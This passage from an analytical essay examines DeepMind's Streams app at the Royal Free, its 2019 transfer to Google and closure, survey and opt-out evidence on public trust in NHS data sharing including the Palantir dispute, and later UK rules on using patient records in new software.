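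On 18 September 2019, DeepMind (2019) published King's announcement that the ten months of talks were over. He said the company had taken time to get the "full consent and cooperation of our partners", the hospitals, which could ask questions and choose whether to continue. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone asked the patients. Business Insider's *Google is finally absorbing a healthcare business* reported that Suleyman, who had led DeepMind's health work from the start, was on leave by then for unclear reasons.

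DeepMind had been working with six trusts. The table is based on Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019).

| Trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Signed with Google |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Signed with Google |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, which it tried in 2018 and then stopped using | Signed with Google |
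| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on using AI to read eye scans | Signed with Google |
| University College London Hospitals (UCLH) | Research on using AI to plan radiotherapy | Signed with Google |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under assessment | Ended its contract |

Yeovil said that a hospital considering new technology has to ask whether it makes care safer and more effective and whether it fits the way staff already work. After assessing Streams with DeepMind, it had found the system "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". In a comment on Digital Health's article, a reader who had once been responsible for patient confidentiality at Yeovil praised the hospital for protecting patients' privacy, but the hospital had not given privacy as a reason. It also said it would remain an "anchor partner" of Google Health and keep discussing new technology with the company,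 so its decision is not good evidence of a revolt against Google.

Taunton's signature is equally weak evidence that the trust was enthusiastic. It had already stopped using Streams but had two years left on its contract, which it transferred so that it could continue to work with Google.

The Royal Free's new agreement was the most significant, because its app, Streams, held the most disputed records. The Trust planned to move Streams to Google's cloud, which it said would make the app more reliable and let Barnet Hospital use it. It stressed that it remained the data controller and would decide how Google could use the data. UCLH gave similar assurances about its research, which used anonymised scans. Only a limited number of researchers could open the scans, for approved purposes, and the system logged each access.

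### Who had signed the contracts

Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so one reader of Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams technology team to join Google* (2018) asked what difference the team's move would make. The question is reasonable, given the history of the Royal Free's contracts.

| Date | Company that signed with the Trust | Who ran Streams |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Google UK Limited | DeepMind |
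| November 2016 | DeepMind Technologies Limited | DeepMind |
| September 2019 | Google Health UK | The former DeepMind team, now part of Google |

The Trust had already dealt with Google before 2019. It signed its first agreement for the project with a Google company, and switched to DeepMind only after the press and regulators had begun to ask questions. DeepMind was the Trust's contractual partner for less than three years.

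The 2019 transfer was more than a formality, even though Google UK Limited had signed the 2015 agreement and rented the space for the servers. DeepMind's staff had built the app and handled the data, and in 2019 both they and the contract moved to Google. The transfer also undid an improvement made in 2016, when new contracts brought the paperwork into line with DeepMind's claim to be separate from Google. Patients who had found this reassuring now learned that the separation had been temporary.

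### Whether DeepMind broke its promise

Julia Powles, by then at New York University, responded on Twitter on the day of the announcement. She wrote that DeepMind had promised "repeatedly, unconditionally" never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google, and was now announcing exactly that. "This isn't transparency, it's trust demolition," she wrote. The BBC used the phrase in its headline, *Google accused of 'trust demolition' over health app*.

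DeepMind told the BBC that patient data remained under its NHS partners' "strict control" and that the move to Google did not change this. It added in Healthcare Innovation's *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise* that its contracts, data protection law and its controls on access still applied. Powles and DeepMind were partly talking about different things. The accusation could mean that Google had linked patients' records to their Google accounts, that Google's staff had gained access to the records, or that Google had become the company processing them for the hospital.

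There is no evidence that Google linked the records to anyone's account. The Linklaters audit found in 2018 that DeepMind had used patient information only for the app and in controlled conditions, according to IAPP's *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app*. A year earlier, the Royal Free had said that the data had never been shared with any Google services, products or ads. Both statements cover the period before Google took over. In September 2019 Medical Device Network reported that Google had no plans to create another panel or to publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done. The hospitals could still enforce the terms, but outsiders could no longer read them. David Maguire of the King's Fund, a health think tank, told *New Scientist* that keeping the contracts private created "an unnecessary uncertainty" (quoted in Farquhar, 2019).

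Google employees almost certainly gained access, if only because DeepMind's Streams team became Google employees. Cían Hughes told the High Court that a few authorised staff had looked at individual records when clinicians reported faults, and somebody had to keep doing that work. A patient was no worse off if the same engineer opened the same record for the same reason under a new employer. It would be more worrying if people elsewhere in Google could also see the records. The companies said that access was still strictly controlled, which may well be true. Hospitals could have checked this kind of claim with the Verifiable Data Audit if DeepMind had finished it.

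Nobody disputes that Google became the Trust's processor. Whether this broke DeepMind's promise depends on which version of the promise is meant. Powles told the *Guardian*, in remarks Kalbag quotes in *Google ‘betrays patient trust’ with DeepMind Health move*, that it was "a sleight of hand" to argue about the wording, because "the whole Streams app is now a Google product". The transfer broke the promise never to associate the data with Google products, if that promise is taken in its ordinary sense. It also broke the statement that DeepMind was not sharing the data with Google, if people took that as a commitment for the future. The website's narrower version, about accounts and services, is less clear, because DeepMind could say that it only ever meant Google's consumer services, such as Gmail and Search. On that interpretation, nobody has shown that DeepMind broke the promise.

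DeepMind deserves most of the blame for this confusion. Its own reviewers had asked it in June to explain what the promise meant, and it announced the transfer in November without doing so. Hassabis and his co-authors also wrote that DeepMind had joined Google in 2014 partly so that Google's scale could help spread DeepMind's inventions. If Google was always likely to take over a successful product, DeepMind should have told patients that when it launched Streams. A more honest promise would have been that whoever ran the app would never use the records for advertising or combine them with Google's other data.

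Other companies' broken assurances made people more suspicious. The BBC compared the transfer to that of Nest, a maker of thermostats and security cameras. Nest had operated separately from Google and promised not to share data with it, but Google absorbed it in February 2018. City A.M. pointed to WhatsApp, whose users' data Facebook had said it would keep separate. These cases show that an owner can reverse a subsidiary's promise, as the panel had feared, but not that Google misused any hospital records.

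Some critics also objected that the NHS would get nothing if Google sold Streams around the world, even though NHS staff and hospitals had helped to improve it. According to Silicon UK, Google was legally free to do this because the app contained no NHS intellectual property. Linklaters had credited the app's benefits to a well-designed interface and solid data management, not to anything learned from patients' records. The NHS could still have asked for a share of the income in return for its help, but there was soon no prospect of any income.

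The ICO did not try to stop the transfer. It told the BBC that it expected the measures from its audit to stay in place under Google. The Trust kept the same legal duties to patients, and Google took over DeepMind's role as processor. Patients lost the panel, the published contracts and the assurance that a company other than Google was looking after their records.

### The closure of Streams

Google decided to close Streams less than two years after the hospitals signed. In mid-August 2021, days after Google announced Feinberg's departure, a leaked memo revealed that the company was breaking up its Google Health division, according to ASCP's *Tech Giants Continue Efforts to Disrupt Healthcare Despite Google Health Shutdown* (2021). Later that month Google confirmed that it would also close Streams, Business Insider reported. Google said it had decided this before the reorganisation, according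 to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*.

By then the contracts with the other trusts had run out, according to Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination*, and only the Royal Free was still using the app. Google said the Trust would keep using it "for the near future" and gave no end date.

Even the Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect AKI, the app's original purpose, in about November 2019, two months after it had signed with Google and announced plans to extend Streams to Barnet. From then on, staff presumably used it mainly to look up test results and other patient information on their phones. The Trust had dropped Streams completely by the end of January 2023, and the app never became the AI-powered assistant that Hassabis and his colleagues had described.

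Less is known about what happened to the stored data. The Royal Free's 2016 contract had required DeepMind to return or destroy the records when the contract ended, unless the two sides extended it. But Google replaced that contract with its own in 2019 and did not publish the new terms. The Trust was still using Streams when the press covered the app's closure in 2021, so Google could not yet have deleted everything. UCLH ended its partnership with Google Health that year and said that Google had deleted the data it held, according to All Global News' *Google Shutters Streams UK Clinician Support App*, a rewritten version of a TechCrunch report. That data came from UCLH's radiotherapy research and not from Streams, so its deletion is not evidence of what happened to the Royal Free's records.

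In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. The Royal Free had dropped Streams by then, so the merger did not affect how the hospital used its records. But even if the Streams team had stayed at DeepMind in 2018, the merger would have put it under Google's direct control less than five years later.

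## What the evidence shows about public trust

Julia Powles called the move to Google "trust demolition", and the *Guardian* ran its report under a headline about a betrayal of patients' trust. Both were judgements about DeepMind's behaviour. Showing that the public trusted the NHS or technology companies less as a result would require evidence about millions of people, most of whom had never been patients at the Royal Free.

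Evidence about public trust could come from statements by critics and officials, opinion polls, or patients' actions, such as opting out of data sharing. These don't always match. A campaigner may be furious about a contract that most patients have never heard of, and someone who tells a pollster she distrusts Google may never fill in an opt-out form.

### A standard warning

Commentators linked the project to mistrust within days of the *New Scientist* report. A blog post published by The BMJ in May 2016 discussed the deal alongside people's lack of trust in how the health service used their records. It attributed some of this mistrust to "other flawed initiatives", so on this account the NHS had a trust problem before anyone knew what data DeepMind held.

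Officials took the transfer to Google seriously. In a parliamentary answer on 6 December 2018, the health minister O'Shaughnessy (2018) promised to seek a full explanation from Google, including why the company had halted the review panel and how it would replace it. In August 2019 Caldicott called the case a "cautionary tale" that could help other hospitals to innovate without losing patients' trust, though she did not claim to have measured any loss of trust.

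When the Open Data Institute published a survey on health data in 2018, UKAuthority's *ODI says NHS has public trust on data* named care.data and the Royal Free as the two controversies that had made the subject sensitive. People who work on health data still treat the Royal Free case as a standard example of what to avoid. However, they are a small and unusually well-informed group, and their fears about public opinion do not measure what the public thinks.

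In June 2018, five months before DeepMind announced the transfer, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel wrote that public opinion had "turned strongly against the tech giants". It cited their monopolies, their taxes, the harmful content on their platforms and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data about Facebook users. If the panel was right, people were already suspicious of companies like Google for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

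### The one poll about the deal

Only one published national poll appears to have named the Royal Free, Google and DeepMind. YouGov (2016) surveyed 12,337 adults in Great Britain on 4 May 2016, five days after the *New Scientist* report. YouGov told respondents that the Trust had agreed to share 1.6 million encrypted records with DeepMind to develop algorithms for "better predicting kidney disease", and asked whether they approved.

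The five published figures are 9%, 34%, 18%, 17% and 22%. If they follow YouGov's usual order, from strong approval to strong disapproval and then "don't know", 43% approved and 35% disapproved. This does not suggest strong public opposition, but the question described the project inaccurately. Streams ran a fixed formula, and DeepMind was not using the records to develop a predictive algorithm. The word "encrypted" may also have led people to think that DeepMind could not identify the patients. The question also omitted the critics' main complaint, that the Trust had not informed its patients.

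YouGov does not seem to have asked the question again after the Information Commissioner's ruling in 2017 or the transfer in 2018. The poll therefore gives a rough idea of the first reaction but cannot show whether opinion later hardened.

### The claim of a sharp fall

Researchers have reported a steep drop in people's willingness to share health data with companies over these years. The starting point is Ipsos MORI's *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), a survey for the medical research charity the Wellcome Trust, published two months before the *New Scientist* report. Interviewers asked 2,017 adults in Great Britain how far they would support commercial organisations having access to their health data for health research. The survey defined health data as information with names, addresses and other personal details removed. Overall, 54% were in favour and 26% against.

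In late 2018, YouGov surveyed more than 3,000 people in the UK and the United States for Imperial College London. Only 5% of British respondents would share their data for commercial purposes. *Public trust in health data sharing has sharply declined, survey reveals*, the college's own news report by Alford, compared this with the earlier Wellcome figure of about half.

Most of the apparent fall from 54% to 5% in under three years probably comes from differences in the surveys' wording. The Wellcome survey asked about research using data without names. The Imperial survey asked people who they would share their health records with, and "commercial purposes" could include advertising or insurance. People also seem to have read the Imperial question in unexpected ways, since a quarter of the British respondents would not share their records with their own doctor, who usually has them already.

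*Data for sale* (Graham, 2021), an article by an Oxford ethicist, also describes a sharp decline, using different numbers. It compares 59% support in the Wellcome survey with research from 2020 in which fewer than 25% would share anonymised data with a for-profit company. But 59% was the figure for people with degrees, and overall support was 54%.

The Wellcome survey itself shows how far wording can move an answer. Ipsos MORI gave different versions of some questions to different parts of its sample, all at the same time:

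- 26% supported insurers using the data to set their prices.
- 49% agreed to companies having access when the question mentioned no safeguard.
- 64% agreed when the question mentioned controls on access.
- 61% wanted companies to do the research if it might lead to new treatments.

Support for commercial use ranged from 26% to 64% within a single survey, even though nobody's trust had changed. Comparing two surveys by different researchers can easily produce a gap of that size.

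Comparing different surveys can also make trust appear to have risen. In 2014 Ipsos MORI found for the Royal Statistical Society that 36% of people trusted the NHS to use data appropriately, according to Understanding Patient Data (2018). Four years later, the Open Data Institute surveyed about 2,000 people and found that 64% trusted the NHS and other healthcare organisations with their personal data. The surveys asked different questions, and the gap between their results doesn't show that the Royal Free case increased trust in the NHS.

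Two polls from 2018 are also hard to compare, although they were only three months apart. Savanta's *Patient Data Survey* (2018), carried out online on 5 and 6 March with about 2,000 people, found that 20% were not confident in the NHS's ability to protect their patient data. Savanta's *Health Data Survey* (2018), carried out from 1 to 3 June with a similar number, found that 25% were not confident that the NHS stored their data securely. The difference might be due to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke between the two polls, or to the change in wording from "protect" to "stored securely". Both polls came after the Commissioner's ruling against the Trust but before the announcement about Google, so they don't measure the transfer's effect on trust.

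The most useful comparison is between two similar surveys that the Health Research Authority and the National Institute for Health Research ran in 2013 and 2018. Confidence that researchers would hold participants' data securely was higher in the second. The period includes care.data, the Royal Free revelations and the ruling. The question was about volunteering for research rather than about an app, so the evidence is only indirect, but it counts against a general collapse of trust before the transfer.

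Understanding Patient Data's *Public attitudes to patient data use* (2018) had warned readers about "cherry-picking" statistics and told them to check the questions and sample sizes. The reports of a sharp fall in trust show why those checks are needed.

### The gap between the NHS and companies

Surveys show much more consistently that people trust the NHS with their data far more than they trust technology companies.

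In June 2019, seven months after the transfer announcement, news outlets reported on a YouGov poll of 2,081 UK adults. ITV News' *Big tech firms cannot be trusted with anonymous NHS data, survey suggests* (2019) reported that 13% trusted multinational technology companies to handle anonymised NHS data confidentially. Pulse's *Over half of UK public do not trust international tech companies* reported that 57% thought these companies could not be trusted to do so. Sensyne Health, a British health technology business, paid for the poll. It had an interest in the result, since respondents also preferred research by universities and by companies that, like Sensyne, were based and regulated in the UK. But surveys by other organisations have had similar results.

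Savanta ComRes (2020) asked UK adults in June 2020 how comfortable they were sharing health data with various bodies. The peer-reviewed survey *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care* asked roughly 400 people how likely they were to let different organisations use their anonymised data for medical research. In May 2026 Kantar's online panel answered questions about NHS partnerships for Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026).

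| Survey | People asked | What they were asked | More trusted body | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savanta ComRes, 19 to 21 June 2020 | 2,072 UK adults | Comfortable sharing health data | NHS, 60% | "Big tech", 25% |
| *Patient Perceptions* | About 408 | Likely to allow use of anonymised data for medical research | NHS, 77.9% | Commercial organisations, 26.4% |
| Understanding Patient Data, 14 to 18 May 2026 | 1,279 UK adults | Support NHS partnerships with this kind of body | Universities and research bodies, about 50% | Technology companies, 35% |

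The gap in public trust predates the Royal Free case. A 2015 European survey by the research institute RAND Europe found that people were averse to letting drug companies, insurers and even academic researchers see their health records. The Royal Free case fits this existing distrust, which may be why it works so well as a warning.

Journalists sometimes connected general polls to the case when the pollsters had not. In November 2019 Sensyne released another YouGov poll, this time of 1,027 healthcare professionals. According to Digital Health's *NHS staff uncomfortable with tech giants handling patient data* (2019), 81% supported analysing anonymised data for faster diagnosis and better treatment, but only 12% were comfortable with a multinational doing it. Business Insider followed the results with an account of DeepMind's contracts moving to Google, though it acknowledged that the survey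 named no company. Readers could easily have thought that NHS staff had given their opinion of the transfer.

Public support also depends on how the data will be used. *Public opinion on sharing data from health services* (Jones, Nelder and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that 29,275 people answered between February and September 2020. Of these, 76% supported sharing identifiable records for direct care without explicit consent, and 20% opposed it. Anyone could take part, so the sample was not representative. In the Wellcome survey, 54% of the 1,043 people who were asked the question wanted the NHS to ask permission before sharing even anonymised data with companies, even if some research might then not happen, while 34% preferred the research to go ahead. The Trust justified sending records to DeepMind as direct care, but to many patients it would have looked more like sharing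 data with a company, which most people want to be asked about first.

### What citizens' juries add

A citizens' jury brings together a small group of ordinary people for several days to hear from experts, question them and reach conclusions. This gives better evidence of what people think once they understand the issue than a poll, which records a quick reaction. A poll is better evidence of what the public thinks at a given moment.

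In 2018 the National Data Guardian and Connected Health Cities, a research programme in the north of England, held a three-day jury on when patients would expect the NHS to share their data. Most jurors found most of the examples reasonable. They were less supportive of sharing data with administrative staff and with university researchers developing AI software, even though the university example involved no technology company.

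The fullest study came just after hospitals had moved their contracts to Google. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with Understanding Patient Data on juries in Taunton, Leeds and London in September 2019 and a survey of 2,095 people in January 2020. The Taunton trust had just signed with Google. According to Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness*, the organisers made clear that jurors were to discuss how partnerships could operate fairly, not whether they should exist. The study therefore could not have shown whether the transfer had turned people against such partnerships.

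The survey suggests a limit on how much damage the case can have done. Almost four years after the *New Scientist* report, 63% of people did not know that the NHS gives third parties access to data, according to results published by Understanding Patient Data. People unaware of the general practice are unlikely to have known about one hospital's contract. Some may have forgotten the news story and kept the suspicion it left behind, but it is hard to believe that the case directly changed most people's minds. The same survey found that 74% wanted the public to have a say in how the NHS uses data, so many people cared about the issue even if they did not know about the practice.

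### Opting out

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use a national data opt-out to stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out does not apply to their own care. According to NHS Digital's *National data opt-out open data*, it replaced an earlier opt-out that patients registered through their GP, and statistics for the national opt-out start in July 2018.

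The series therefore begins too late to show the effect of the 2016 revelations. It covers the transfer, but it is a poor measure of objections to Streams. The Trust treated the app as direct care, so a national opt-out would not have removed anyone's record from it. Patients had to use the Trust's own opt-out for that. The number of patients who had done so before and after each announcement would be the best behavioural evidence, but no published study appears to have analysed it.

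The main surge in opt-outs came in 2021, when NHS Digital planned to collect records from every GP practice in England under a scheme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Campaigners urged patients to opt out before the deadline. More than 107,000 people did so in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to *Observer* figures cited in Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. NHS Digital delayed the scheme. Tazare et al. (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, tracked the weekly figures by age, sex and region, and treat the rise as a response to the government's plan.

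These numbers allow a rough estimate of what happened in the years between. About 1.4 million people is roughly 2.5% of England's population. The national rate ended up above 5%, so it must have been around 2.5% or a little more before the surge. In October 2016 the rate under the older opt-out was 2.2%. On this estimate, opt-outs hardly rose in the period that included the Commissioner's ruling, the transfer to Google and the closure of DeepMind's review panel. (A government letter of 2026 put the rate before the surge at below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with either set of figures.)

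This is evidence against a large effect on behaviour, but it is weaker than it looks because opting out is a poor measure of distrust. Many people don't know they can opt out, and participants in workshops for *Perceptions of anonymised data use and awareness of the NHS data opt-out* pointed out that patients who haven't heard of the opt-out have no real opportunity to use it. Others wrongly think they have already opted out. In the May 2026 tracker, 27% believed they had, while the true rate in England was 5.62%.

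People who said they had opted out were more likely than average to be confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data (64% compared with 52%). Some of them may like having control over their records. A surge in opt-outs like the one in 2021 also depends on a deadline, a form and a campaign telling people to use it, and nobody organised anything similar in November 2018.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

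Measuring the case's effect on trust would have required asking people the same question before and after April 2016, and again before and after November 2018, ideally in more than one place. Suppose that 70% of people in both north London and Manchester trusted the NHS with their records in early 2016, and that a year later the figures were 60% in north London and 67% in Manchester. Manchester's three-point fall would reflect national events, and the other seven points of London's fall might be the effect of the case on local people. This comparison would still miss any effect that national coverage of the case had in Manchester. No published study appears to have attempted it.

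Without such a study, too many other events could explain any change in trust. NHS England postponed care.data in 2014, before the public had heard of Streams, and abandoned it in July 2016, less than three months after the *New Scientist* report. The WannaCry cyber attack disrupted NHS hospitals in May 2017, and Healthwatch England found the next year that people were more aware of negative stories like this one than of positive uses of data. The Cambridge Analytica scandal also broke in 2018.

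*The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty et al., 2024) describes how, during the pandemic, an emergency notice let government health bodies work with large technology companies on confidential patient information, with little explanation of what this meant for privacy. This could have increased suspicion, but the pandemic also showed people what health data could do, which could equally have increased support. By 2021, nobody could have separated the lasting effect of the 2018 announcement from the effects of the pandemic.

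The case plausibly still did some harm, and Graham's distinction between trust and confidence helps explain how. Graham defines trust as a belief about someone's motives or commitments, and confidence as a belief that laws and other rules will make them behave predictably, whatever their motives. A patient who accepted Streams because the contract restricted DeepMind's use of her data had little reason to lose confidence after the transfer, since legal restrictions still applied. But a patient who accepted it because she trusted DeepMind's promise to stay apart from Google had good reason to feel let down. Graham argues that sharing data with companies should not depend on trust at all.

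The case may also have affected public trust through a small number of people who remembered it. medConfidential complained about the Royal Free in 2016 and was still writing about GP data opt-outs a decade later, in *GPDOO numbers* (2026). Campaigners, GPs and journalists who had followed the case would have been quicker to suspect the next project, and could have passed their suspicion on to patients who had never heard of Streams. This is a reasonable guess at what contributed to the 2021 surge in opt-outs, but nobody surveyed the people who opted out about whether DeepMind influenced their decision.

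### Palantir and the Federated Data Platform

The largest current dispute concerns the Federated Data Platform, software that lets NHS organisations connect data held in different places, for example to schedule operations. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the £330 million contract to a group led by the American company Palantir (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*).

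The Royal Free case comes up as a precedent in the debate over Palantir's NHS platform. Waddell's student policy report on the platform, *Sold on data*, cites DeepMind's access to sensitive records as an earlier controversial attempt to modernise the NHS with private help, then argues that such projects depend on public trust. The comparison is limited because Palantir supplies the whole of England under a public contract, whereas DeepMind received one trust's records under an agreement that few people knew about. When ministers needed a comparison for public reaction in 2026, they used the 2021 GP data plan rather than the Royal Free case.

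In May 2023, before the contract was awarded, the campaign group Foxglove commissioned a poll, published as YouGov's *Foxglove NHS Data Sharing* (2023). It asked 1,537 people who had not opted out, or weren't sure, how likely they were to do so if private companies ran the platform and had access to it. Of these, 48% thought it likely, including 30% who thought it very likely. When the platform was announced that year, there were about 20,000 opt-outs, rather than the millions the NHS would have seen if even a small part of that group had followed through.

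That figure comes from a letter that the health minister James Frith wrote to MPs on 21 August 2026, described in The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. Frith reported about 60,000 more opt-outs over the previous four months and attributed them to media interest. "I am concerned about mistrust of Palantir," he wrote, warning that it could make people less willing to share data with the NHS. The increase is about 0.1% of England's population, compared with about 2.5% in 2021.

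News coverage had become hostile. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) examined 1,329 articles about patient data and classed 84% of the 243 on Palantir as negative. Stories about consent and opting out tripled between mid-April and June, while opt-outs rose. The coverage may have prompted people to opt out, but journalists were also reporting on the opt-outs, so the rise in opt-outs may also have increased the coverage.

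Patients who opted out to keep their records away from Palantir did not succeed. In April 2026 the minister Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, that the national opt-out did not then apply to Palantir's NHS data platform. The protest therefore removed data from medical research, which some of these patients may not have wanted at all. By the end of September, 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Palantir NHS data platform*. On 16 November the government nevertheless extended the contract by two years, to March 2029, while it seeks new bids, according to *Palantir and the NHS* by the doctors' campaign group EveryDoctor.

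The May 2026 tracker asked people about Palantir by name. No survey seems to have done the same for Google after the transfer. A third of respondents remembered seeing stories about Palantir. Of these, 41% said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they had not. The stories had no clear effect on support for using patient data: 35% said they had become more supportive and 33% said they had not. People can also misjudge what has changed their minds. Among those who remembered stories about UK Biobank, a research database that had a data breach that April, 43% said the coverage had made them more supportive.

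The tracker's repeated questions are more informative. Between July 2025 and May 2026, the share of people confident in the security of their health data fell from 58% to 52%, a statistically significant drop. The question was the same each time, so wording cannot explain the drop. But the Biobank breach and the row over Palantir both happened in those ten months, so it is impossible to tell how much either contributed to it.

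## How the rules for using patient records in new software changed

NHS principles dating from 1997 already called for using no more confidential information than necessary. The Royal Free therefore did not need new rules to know that a test on a few hundred patients required fewer than 1.6 million records. Changes since then have made each failure in the case harder to repeat, but they vary in legal force and in how much the case influenced them.

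| Failure in the case | What addresses it now | Force | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients did not know | Eighth Caldicott Principle (2020) | Guidance | Same concern, but no stated link |
| The Trust treated testing as direct care | Advice and guidance on developing health technology | Guidance, backed by the duty of confidentiality | The case itself |
| The impact assessment came too late | UK GDPR (2018) | Law | European Union |
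| Vague commercial terms | Government code (2018) and principles for data deals (2019) | Guidance | Partly the case |
| A company held a full copy of the records | Secure data environments | Policy, and a condition of some data releases | Mainly research during the pandemic |

### Telling patients

Caldicott's first six principles for handling confidential information appeared in 1997, and she added a seventh in 2013. In the National Data Guardian's *NDG progress report 2019-20* (2020), she wrote that she was considering an eighth, to remind staff that there should be "no surprises" for patients about how the NHS had used their data. The eighth principle became part of *The Caldicott Principles* in December 2020. At a minimum, an organisation must give people accessible and relevant information about how and why it uses their confidential information and what choices they have, and some uses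 call for more engagement.

The general notice on the Trust's website in 2016 would almost certainly fail this test, because it named neither DeepMind nor the project. But the principle lets the organisation choose how to inform patients, so a hospital could still argue that posters in reception were enough, even for someone who last visited in 2012.

The National Data Guardian's *Caldicott Principles*, which records the outcome of the consultation on the change, does not mention the Royal Free. Only 19 of the 194 people who answered the written survey did so as members of the public, though another 88 people joined focus groups. Caldicott had long argued for "no surprises", so the Royal Free case probably gave her a good reason to write down an idea she already held.

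A hospital cannot be fined just for breaching a Caldicott principle. The plan to collect every GP practice's records, which set off the surge in opt-outs in 2021, came months after the eighth principle was added. *Data driven innovation*, an article by Caldicott's successor as National Data Guardian, cites the delay to that plan as an example of what happens when organisations do not keep people informed and involved.

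### Testing with real records

The guidance on testing has the most direct link to the case. Caldicott and Denham agreed in 2018 that hospitals needed more advice, and the Health Research Authority (HRA) arranged a workshop on the subject for that September. A year later, when Caldicott published her letters about the Royal Free, she announced in the same article that her office was helping the HRA clarify and update its guidance on using patient data to develop healthcare technology.

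In her 2018 letter about Streams, the National Data Guardian set out what she wanted guidance on using patient records in new software to cover on confidentiality. She said organisations should consider whether the amount of data is proportionate, what they have told patients and what patients would expect. The more unexpected or controversial the use, the more work an organisation should do to bring it within those expectations. A hospital that followed this advice would give a supplier only the test patients' records until the app was ready.

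However, no statute defines where testing ends and care begins. The statutory guidance *NHS England's protection of patient data* stops NHS England from passing on confidential data unless the recipient has a lawful basis under the duty of confidentiality, but it does not cover what a hospital needs when it tests an app. A hospital willing to take a risk could also cite the High Court's view in *Prismall* that the tests were direct care. Its lawyers would have to explain why the court's view should prevail over the regulators', and they might succeed.

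### Assessing the risks first

In 2017 the ICO advised hospitals to carry out a privacy impact assessment "as soon as practicable", as part of planning. Since May 2018 this has been a legal duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit as the UK GDPR. An organisation must assess a project before it starts processing data if the project is likely to put people at high risk, such as one that uses health data on a large scale. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk that the assessment finds, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

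The Trust's late draft of January 2016 would now be evidence of a breach. The European Union adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, two days before the *New Scientist* report, so the case did not prompt the change.

The regulation also lets the ICO fine data processors such as DeepMind, as well as the hospitals they work for. The maximum fine for either has risen from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

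Nobody has to publish the assessment, which weakens the duty. medConfidential's complaint about a later project, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), alleged that NHS England had promised to publish its assessments for the Federated Data Platform and had not done so. Patients cannot easily tell whether an unpublished assessment covered the right questions or was written in time.

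### Commercial terms

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI warned against repeating the Royal Free controversy and asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data. That September the government published a code of conduct for data-driven health technology, asking among other things for commercial terms that shared the benefits fairly. In July 2019 the government added five principles for deals involving NHS data. Under these principles, hospital boards are responsible for getting fair terms, no company may be given exclusive use of raw data, and the arrangements should be transparent.

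These documents address gaps in the 2015 agreement, which did not mention what either side would pay or receive, but they are only guidance. Two months after the principles appeared, five NHS trusts signed contracts with Google, and Google had no plans to publish the contracts.

### If the supplier is bought

If a hospital hires a small company to run an alert app and an advertising group then buys that company, the hospital's options depend on how the group carries out the purchase.

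If the group buys Alder's shares and changes nothing else, the hospital still has a contract with Alder. Ordinary contract law gives the hospital no say in who owns its supplier, so it needs a change-of-control clause. Public bodies often include one in their contracts, and it typically lets the customer end the contract if the supplier is sold without approval. The hospital can use the clause to insist on new safeguards before it agrees to stay, but without one it can only enforce the existing terms until they expire.

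The group needs the hospital's consent to take over the contract. If it leaves the contract with Alder but moves the records to its own servers, the UK GDPR applies. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor, and when the service ends it must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. The 1998 Act contained neither rule, so in 2015 the Trust had to rely on the terms of its agreement.

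By the time Google took over Streams, though, the Trust had most of these powers. The GDPR was in force, and the Trust could have refused to transfer its contract, as Yeovil did. A change-of-control clause might not have helped, because Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google before and after the move, and such clauses often exempt reorganisations within a group.

A hospital could now ask a supplier for more than the law requires. The contract could commit the supplier to keeping the app separate from its owner's other businesses, keeping outside reviewers and publishing any new terms, and these promises could also cover transfers within a corporate group. If a supplier makes such promises only on its website, as DeepMind did, its next owner can drop them. A hospital's right to leave the contract is also of little use if doctors depend on the app and no other supplier can replace it quickly.

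### Analysing records without copying them

A secure data environment is a computer system that lets approved researchers analyse records but not take them away. Suppose a university wants to know whether a drug raises the risk of kidney injury. Under the older method, NHS England would send it a file with millions of rows. In a secure environment, the researchers log in, run their analysis there and ask to export a table of results. NHS staff check the table before releasing it. If it showed, for example, that exactly one person over 90 in a small town had a rare disease, they would have that figure removed.

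The idea came more from the pandemic and a government-commissioned review of health data by Ben Goldacre than from the Royal Free. The University of Oxford developed OpenSAFELY, a platform that let researchers analyse anonymised GP records to study Covid-19. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that the government has since told practices to join it. Under NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025), the legal basis for that service expires on 31 March 2027 unless ministers change the date.

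Applicants can still ask for a copy of the data, but they now have to justify the request. On 5 June 2025 the group that advises NHS England on access to data considered a doctoral project at the University of Leeds on careers in the NHS, for which the researchers wanted a copy. The minutes of that meeting, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record that the group wanted a "strong justification" for the copy, asked why the project needed every sensitive field, and did not support the project as it stood. Nobody outside the partnership asked the Trust such questions in 2015.

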